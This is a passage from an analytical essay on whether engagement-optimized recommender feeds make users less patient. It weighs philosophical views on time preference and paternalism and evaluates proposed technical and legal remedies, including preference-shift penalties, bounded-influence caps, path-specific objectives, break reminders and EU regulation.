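Philosophers have long distrusted preferences that people acquire without noticing. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, which forms without the person's awareness rather than through a deliberate effort to change what they want. The student's case is a little different, because the feed added an option and took none away, but she too would end up with a preference she hadn't chosen and couldn't explain.

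People pick up many harmless preferences without noticing, so hidden causes can't be the whole objection. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) looks at how a preference affects the person's life. Khader is suspicious of preferences that conflict with someone's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. Spending an evening on a feed doesn't threaten anyone's basic flourishing, but dropping out of school might. On this approach, only severe induced impatience would justify distrusting what the user now wants.

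*Recommended Selves* connects openness with authenticity, which it says requires people to understand themselves and to act on desires they endorse on reflection. Recommenders make it harder to act on those desires because they learn from behavior, which doesn't show which desires people endorse. But recommendations can also help people understand themselves. The paper cites a journalist who realized she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify recommended to her.

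This kind of self-discovery can go wrong if users don't know why they are shown particular content. In one of the paper's invented cases, a progressive Muslim woman gets many recommendations aimed at conservative Muslims because of the neighborhood she lives in. She wrongly concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives. An impatient user could make a similar mistake by concluding that she has always been bad at planning. Endorsement is less help here, because a feed that changed the student's k might also change her view of how much planning a good life needs, and she would then sincerely endorse her impatience.

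The lessons also do better on **benefit**. In the example, they exchange a benefit of 5 for one of 20, and the feed does the reverse. This comparison doesn't discount later benefits, so someone who thinks nearness in time matters in itself will not accept it. Benefit isn't enough either, because a school that secretly conditioned children to be patient would produce the same gain, and most parents would be angry to find out.

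The purpose behind a change in someone's preferences doesn't settle whether the change harms them. If a ranker raised the student's discount rate, k, as a side effect, she would lose just as much as if somebody had intended it, and a company that made its customers more patient in order to sell them pensions might do them good. Purpose mostly helps predict what will happen when something goes wrong. A school that found its lessons were making children anxious would have a reason to stop, while a company that cares only about engagement has no such reason as long as engagement is rising.

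Openness and benefit together explain most of the difference, and an adult's informed consent can take the place of benefit. Even so, Pettigrew gives a reason to watch schools as closely as companies. He thinks a government abuses its power if it shapes what its citizens want in ways they wouldn't have chosen, and he suggests the same may be true of anyone with great power over people's lives. If someone hasn't yet decided how much weight to give her future, he would allow nudging her toward a particular weight only with strong evidence that she would have settled on it herself. A school would need such evidence about its pupils, most of whom have never thought about how much weight to give their futures.

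### Is it a mistake to favor the near future?

If impatience is irrational, someone who reduces it is only correcting an error. Plato's Socrates thought it was irrational. He compared near pleasures to nearby objects, which look larger than distant ones of the same size, and concluded that people need a way to measure pleasures correctly.

Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, tests this view on an imaginary man called Proximus, who cares more about the near future simply because it is near. Proximus knows all the facts, thinks clearly and has no regrets, yet he will accept a much worse pain later to avoid a mild one soon. The best objection is that a pain hurts just as much when it comes later. But someone who thinks it rational to care most about her own pain can't use this argument without undermining her own position, because other people's pain hurts just as much as hers.

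Parfit describes a patient who wakes up in a hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours, because the pain would be over. If it is rational to care less about past pain, it is hard to say why it is irrational to care less about pain in the distant future.

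In *Time Biases* (2018), Meghan Sullivan accepts the comparison and rejects both attitudes. She argues that rational preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, and that a mere difference in time is arbitrary. Her view is consistent, but it implies that the patient should hope for the hour of surgery still to come. Scheffler observes in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* (2021) that most people have firm preferences that conflict with equal concern for every part of their lives. *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* notes that philosophers since Parfit have struggled to explain what is irrational about favoring the near.

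Pettigrew thinks that uncertainty about the future, which is one defense of discounting, explains only a little of it. Someone who prefers one block of chocolate today to two in a week would need to believe she had a 50% chance of dying first. By the same reasoning, the student with a k of 0.15 would need to think she had an 82% chance of never benefiting from her studying.

Pettigrew prefers a defense of discounting that comes from Parfit. People share fewer memories, hopes and beliefs with their distant future selves than with their near ones, and it can be reasonable to care less about someone you have less in common with. That might justify some discounting over 30 years. It can't explain why the student gives herself a month from now only 18% of full weight, when almost everything about her will be the same. It couldn't justify the rise in her k either, unless the feed had also weakened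 her connection to her later self.

Economists most often object that people whose plans reverse can lose money for nothing. Ten days ahead, the student with a k of 0.15 values scrolling at 2.0 and studying at 2.9, so she would pay a little to have the app blocked that evening. On the evening itself, she would pay a little more to unblock it. She ends up scrolling, as she would have done anyway, and has paid twice. Pettigrew doesn't think this makes her irrational, because her selves at different times may reasonably disagree. The objection also applies only to people whose preferences reverse. A steady exponential discounter with a δ of 0.945 is just as impatient on the evening, but nobody could exploit her this way.

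There is a reasonable case that present bias is a mistake, but a much weaker case that a high discount rate is one. An argument against feeds that assumes impatience is irrational would depend on a claim philosophers haven't settled.

### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who wants to protect the student's patience may only be imposing their own idea of how to live. She, like Proximus, may know exactly what she gives up by scrolling, enjoy her evenings and regret nothing. Many participants in the American experiment with app time limits didn't want to change how much they used their phones. Researchers, teachers and regulators mostly got where they are by postponing rewards, and they could easily mistake their own temperament for good sense. People with little money may also have good reasons to take what they can get today.

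The economist Robert Sugden makes a similar objection to nudging. By Sunstein's account, Sugden accepts nudges that help people with self-control problems they acknowledge, but thinks such cases are rare. In other cases, nudgers have to appeal to hidden preferences that people would supposedly have if they made no mistakes. Sugden doubts that such preferences exist, and thinks that acting on them is simply paternalism.

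Sunstein replies that self-control problems are common. In an online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had at least some problem with self-control. The question first told them that many people believe they have one, which probably raised the figure, and people can admit to a problem without asking a company to fix it. The time-limit experiment provides better evidence, since most participants restricted their own use without being paid to.

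Sunstein also accepts the label. He defends a mild paternalism about means, comparing it to a car's navigation device, which may find a better route than the driver would but leaves the destination to the driver. Overriding people's ends is harder to defend, and a discount rate isn't clearly a means or an end. The student's impatience is a bad means to her own end if she wants a good exam result and keeps failing to study, but it is part of what she wants if she simply cares less about next month than she used to.

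Pettigrew's answer depends on how a person came to her view about discounting the future. If she discounts heavily because a supposed expert misled her about what is rational, others may legitimately nudge her toward the view she would hold with better evidence. If she knows the arguments and still favors heavy discounting, they should respect that. A student whose discount rate, k, rose without her noticing hasn't weighed any arguments, so respect for her judgment doesn't require anyone to leave k where the feed put it. If she later learns what happened, thinks it over and prefers her new outlook, pushing her back would be paternalism about ends.

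The charge is therefore much weaker against preventing a change than against reversing one. A rule that companies may not alter people's patience without asking doesn't assume that any particular k is correct, and it would apply equally to an app that covertly made its users thriftier. The rule isn't perfectly neutral, because every feed may change people somewhat. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral, since every design makes some actions easier and others harder. They add that societies already shape preferences on purpose, such as by teaching fairness in schools and discouraging smoking. If every ranking moves k a little, the rule needs a comparison point, and choosing one raises the same difficulty as asking what the student would have wanted without the system.

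Getting the user's agreement before reversing a change would answer the objection that the reversal is paternalistic, but the change itself may affect whether she agrees. Suppose a course in patience takes effort that she weighs at 3 on the day and brings a benefit worth 10 after 30 days. At a discount rate (k) of 0.05, the benefit is worth 4.0 to her today, so she signs up. At 0.15, it is worth 1.8, so she declines. If the course starts in 30 days and she has to commit now, the effort counts for 0.5 and the benefit for 1.0 even at the higher rate, so she signs up at either rate. If her preferences reverse in this way, asking her well in advance gets an answer that doesn't depend on whether the feed raised her discount rate.

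## What can designers and regulators do about induced impatience?

Nobody has shown that feeds make people less patient in general, so nobody has tested a remedy for that effect. Most of the available remedies target related problems, such as drifting tastes, regretted viewing and late-night scrolling. Several would protect users' patience only if a company could measure it.

### Penalizing the change

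A company could lower a recommender's score whenever the recommender changes what users want. Carroll and colleagues tried this with their simulated users. Their new score gave equal weight to how well users' choices suited three sets of tastes: their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. A recommender that changes people's tastes and then caters to the new ones does well on the first and badly on the other two.

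| Long-horizon recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty largely prevented the harm but reduced engagement by about 30%. The company would have gotten slightly more engagement (5.71) from a recommender that had no penalty and didn't plan ahead.

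Real companies can't directly observe their users' tastes, so the researchers trained a second model to infer tastes from past feeds and choices, and to forecast how those tastes would change under a new recommender. The forecasts ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the value of the harmful one. Its predicted value, measured by users' original tastes, was 1.28, but the true value was slightly below zero.

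Patience would be harder to infer than taste. Someone who likes football clicks on football, but someone who scrolls all evening may have a high discount rate, a strong present bias or no better way to spend the time. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the "preferences" they study are momentary tastes and don't capture what people want in the long term.

### Capping the change

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit, which they call bounded influence. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a baseline:

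gap at time t = distance(expected preferences under the system, expected preferences under the baseline).

Under Kanwal and Tran's rule, a system is acceptable only if the gap never exceeds a cap and the sum of the gaps over time stays within a fixed budget. They haven't tested the rule, and they leave others to choose the distance, cap, budget and baseline.

The result can depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a feed raises a student's discount rate (k) by 0.01 a month, from 0.05 to 0.15 after ten months. Each monthly gap between k and the baseline is capped at 0.05, and the budget for the ten gaps combined is 0.30.

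| Baseline | k after ten months under the baseline | Largest gap | Sum of gaps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival app | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.165 | Passes |
| The same app with posts in date order | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.33 | Fails |
| No feed, k stays the same | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Fails |
| No feed, the student grows more patient | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.66 | Fails |

A company would prefer the first baseline. The last may be the fairest for a student in her late teens, since people tend to become somewhat more patient at that age. But nobody can observe how patient she would have been without the feed. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. An educational system, for example, might have to match a human tutor.

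They also concede that comparing with no intervention isn't good enough when someone's existing preferences reflect an addiction. If years of scrolling had raised the student's k to 0.15, and it would stay there without help, an app that brought it back to 0.05 would break the cap, because the rule treats a recovery like any other change.

As written, the formula also misses some harmful changes. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits only how far they move from the baseline. A feed could raise k by 0.05 overnight without exceeding the cap. And because the formula uses expected preferences, a feed with a 10% chance of raising someone's k by 0.10 has an expected effect of only 0.01. A regulator would have to look at the worst-affected users as well as the average.

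Another of their constraints limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and her longer-term commitments. It would count against a feed that kept the student scrolling when she had planned to study. But a feed could remove that conflict by making her stop caring about the exam.

### Removing the incentive

Engineers could instead let users' preferences change but give the system nothing to gain from changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how. The designer picks something the system shouldn't use as a means to an end, such as the user's patience. Training then values each action as if the user's patience would develop as it does under a baseline, whatever the action really does to it.

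Suppose a recommender can show the student one of two clips tonight. The first keeps her watching for 30 minutes. The second keeps her watching for only 20 but raises her k from 0.05 to 0.15, so tomorrow she scrolls for an hour instead of studying. An ordinary long-horizon recommender picks the second clip because it yields 80 minutes in total. A recommender with a path-specific objective that holds k at 0.05 counts only the 20 minutes, so it picks the first.

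This doesn't help if the harmful clip is also the more engaging one tonight. If the second clip held her for 40 minutes, the recommender would show it under either objective, and her k would rise as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where a program regularly copies the best-scoring recommenders. They corrected the scores used for copying, which is roughly like a company correcting its A/B test results. They tried three baselines: users' tastes under random recommendations, a simple rule for how tastes drift, and tastes fixed at their starting point. All three slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. None stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users always became more interested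 in whatever they saw.

The method also lets a system exploit changes it didn't aim to cause. In a toy example, an agent must fetch an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, but if the person ends up in the river by accident, it uses the short path. Similarly, if a rival app made the student impatient, a recommender trained this way could still exploit her impatience.

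Checking that the method works would also be difficult. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't separate engagement that comes through a change in the user from engagement that doesn't. A company would have to rely on a model of how patience changes, and no good one exists.

### Asking people what they value

Engagement is a poor measure of what people want, so a company could train its recommender on something else. One difficulty is that people often don't choose what they rate highly. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) mentions that one of its authors rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

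In their model, everything a person could do has a real value u and a temptation v. She picks the option with the highest

λu + (1 − λ)v,

where λ is the weight she puts on real value when choosing. Her options include activities away from the platform. The best recommender doesn't simply suggest the most valuable item. It suggests whichever item leads her to the best final choice, which may be to close the app.

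The researchers' examples are a student who should be studying and a user who might otherwise gamble online. The numbers here are invented, with λ = 0.25. Studying has a value of 10 and a temptation of 2, so it scores 4. Gambling has a value of −5 and a temptation of 8, so it scores 4.75.

| Recommended video | Score | If the alternative is studying | If the alternative is gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
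| Cats (value 2, temptation 9) | 7.25 | Watches, gets 2 | Watches, gets 2 |
| Popular science (value 5, temptation 7) | 6.5 | Watches, gets 5 | Watches, gets 5 |
| Lecture on AI (value 6, temptation 2) | 3 | Studies, gets 10 | Gambles, gets −5 |

A recommender that maximizes clicks shows cats to both the student and the gambler. One that maximizes real value shows them both the lecture, after which the student returns to her books and the gambler goes to the casino. The best policy is to show the student the lecture and the gambler popular science.

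To do this, the platform has to estimate value and temptation separately. Anwar and colleagues assume that people think more about real value when they rate something than when they choose it, so a gap between ratings and choices reveals temptation. The platform would use brief surveys to learn how worthwhile people's alternatives are. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, their recommender beat versions based on clicks or ratings alone, even when it had to estimate these quantities.

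The researchers also used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The data didn't include which films people had been offered, so they simulated those offers. They then fitted their own model to the result and tested the recommender on users who behaved as the model predicted. This shows that the method can run on real ratings, but it is weak evidence that it would help real viewers. The researchers say the method suits services like Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than social feeds, where people consume most of what appears. It seems an even poorer fit for short-video feeds, which start the next clip automatically.

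Companies can make smaller changes more easily. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied tolerance, their term for continuing to watch something after realizing you don't want it. Most recommenders record this as interest. After two surveys of 6,644 and 3,864 people, they tested recommenders that treated signs of tolerance, such as shallow viewing, differently from interest. On a video platform with millions of users, this raised the share of people who came back the next day by up to 0.67%.

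This is encouraging because the company gained by wasting less of its users' time. But returning the next day is also engagement, and people may do it out of habit. The method would also miss someone who enjoys every clip and still puts off studying.

Surveys and ratings are most useful when a feed exploits impatience that users regret. If the feed has changed what users value on reflection, their answers will change too. A student who no longer cares much about next month may honestly rate an evening of scrolling as time well spent.

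### Breaks and reminders

Many apps let users schedule reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld's model of well-timed breaks also predicts how often people would open an app that suggested them. Let α be the rate at which use fades without good recommendations, β the strength of the recommendations' pull, and p the share of requests that the app answers with a break. (This β has nothing to do with present bias.) In the long run, a user's requests settle at a rate proportional to

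(1/(1 − p)) × (1 − α/(β(1 − p))).

If β is four times α, this equals 0.75 without breaks and 1.0 when half of all requests lead to a break. Someone who would make six requests a day without breaks makes eight with them, but receives recommendations for only four. Breaks timed to maximize engagement could therefore reduce viewing while strengthening the habit of checking.

Reminders can also backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyzes an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the ranker boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

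Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.2% in the group with the bonus. The bonus lasted about a week, but eight weeks later late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The researchers think the ranker had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. When those people watched the reminders, the ranker adjusted to their response and showed them more entertainment. The shares of games and anime in their feeds rose, and the shares of books and current affairs fell.

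The effect is surprisingly large. Only 18% of the group with the bonus received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Among people who saw one because of the bonus, the reminder, a video that typically lasted under 30 seconds, raised late-night use by an estimated 93%. The changes in their feeds look too small to explain that. Games, which gained most, went from 3.9% of recommended videos to about 4.1%. People also played a larger share of what the ranker offered in almost every category, which could mean it had become better at choosing videos within each one. The random assignment makes it likely that the campaign increased use, but the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the exact figures.

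The reminders were entertaining videos in the feed, so the result isn't evidence against breaks in general. Time limits reduced social media use in the American experiment, and a five-minute break helped viewers in Bao's simulations. A company could show reminders outside the feed and keep people's responses to them out of the ranker's training data.

Even a well-designed break helps only people whose plans are better than their impulses. If a feed has strengthened the student's present bias, a few minutes' wait may be enough to remind her that she meant to study. If it has instead lowered her discount factor (δ) so that she now plans to scroll, she will wait and then keep scrolling.

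### Leaving it to the user

Users can sometimes correct a feed themselves by ignoring what they don't want to see more of, but this takes foresight. In the earlier example from Shirali's model, with a tempting item worth 8 and a rewarding one worth 10, a user had to look more than five recommendations ahead.

Shirali finds that a small, costly signal, such as an extra click, makes this much easier. The user can watch the tempting item and also press a button to say that she would rather have something else. People who prefer tempting items have no reason to press it, so the recommender can learn from those who do. Let a be the value of the tempting item, b the value of the rewarding one, c the effort of pressing the button and γ her discount factor from one recommendation to the next. If one press is enough, pressing is worthwhile when

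a − c + γb/(1 − γ) > a/(1 − γ).

In terms of her horizon, 1/(1 − γ), this becomes

1/(1 − γ) > 1 + c/(b − a).

If pressing the button lowers her utility by 1, she needs a horizon of 1.5 recommendations to press it. A feed that shortened her horizon from seven recommendations to four would stop her from refusing tempting items, but she would still press the button.

User controls would also be less effective if a feed made people less patient over days and weeks. Suppose finding the right settings takes effort worth 2 to the student today and improves her feed by 0.1 every day from tomorrow. With a daily discount factor (δ) of 0.97, the improvement is worth 0.1 × 0.97/0.03 = 3.2 to her now, so she changes the settings. If δ has fallen to 0.945, the improvement is worth only 1.7, so she doesn't change them. The people whom the feed had made least patient would be least likely to protect themselves,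 so safer settings should be the default. A user who has come to prefer the tempting items won't use the controls, however easy they are.

### Measuring patience directly

A company needs to know how it affects users' patience before it can limit that effect. The best way to measure it would be to keep randomly chosen groups of users on different feeds for a year or more and test their discounting outside the app. Luo and colleagues show that a platform can follow such groups for months after a change. They argue that companies should judge changes to a feed by long-term results, because a short test can miss what the ranker learns from users' reactions.

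This wouldn't take many people. Even if only 5% of those invited took part, the platform could detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations by inviting about 31,400 people per group. Some features of the design would matter more than its size:

- **Who answers.** If a feed made people impatient and the most impatient didn't finish the questionnaire, the groups could look equally patient. Researchers should test people before the experiment as well, and pay them to finish. They should also follow up those who quit the app.
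- **Which rewards.** As well as money, the tests should include choices between entertainment and tedious work, like those in the Ugandan experiment. They should also ask people how much they plan to scroll next week, and compare that with what they do.
- **What the groups see.** If both feeds reduce patience equally, the groups won't differ. A third group, paid to stay off the app, would help to reveal this.

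The company would also have to keep the answers out of the recommender's training data. Otherwise the recommender might learn to show people videos about their future just before a test, which could raise their scores without any lasting change.

These measurements would make caps and penalties much more practical, because engineers could use them to check their forecasts of how a feed changes people. But a company has little reason to take measurements that might show its product is harmful, and even less reason to publish them.

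### What the law covers

Courts have started to hold companies responsible for addictive design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in K.G.M. v. Meta found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge upheld the $6 million verdict in June (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube also appealed (KFBK News Radio, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

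The case concerned compulsive use, not changed time preferences. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), the jury held the companies liable for harming the woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. A student who had become less patient but was healthy and content with her evenings could not show a similar injury.

She would also struggle to prove that the feed was responsible. A person's score varies so much between tests that an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be undetectable in any one person, even if it were real and affected millions. Individual lawsuits are therefore a poor way to address a small change in many people's patience, though they may lead companies to drop features that would also have caused one.

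The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks across their whole service, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Its preamble mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioral addictions. In 2024, TikTok committed to withdrawing from the EU a program that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations.

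These actions also target compulsive use. The act's wording might be broad enough to cover a loss of patience, but a regulator would first need evidence that feeds cause that loss and that the harm is serious. Large platforms must also offer a version of their recommender that isn't based on profiling, but users have to find it and switch to it themselves.

The act lets approved researchers request data from platforms to study such risks. This data alone won't settle whether platforms shift users' time preferences, because viewing records don't include anyone's discount rate. Requiring the largest platforms to run randomized comparisons and publish the results would provide better evidence, and regulators could do this without deciding how patient people ought to be.
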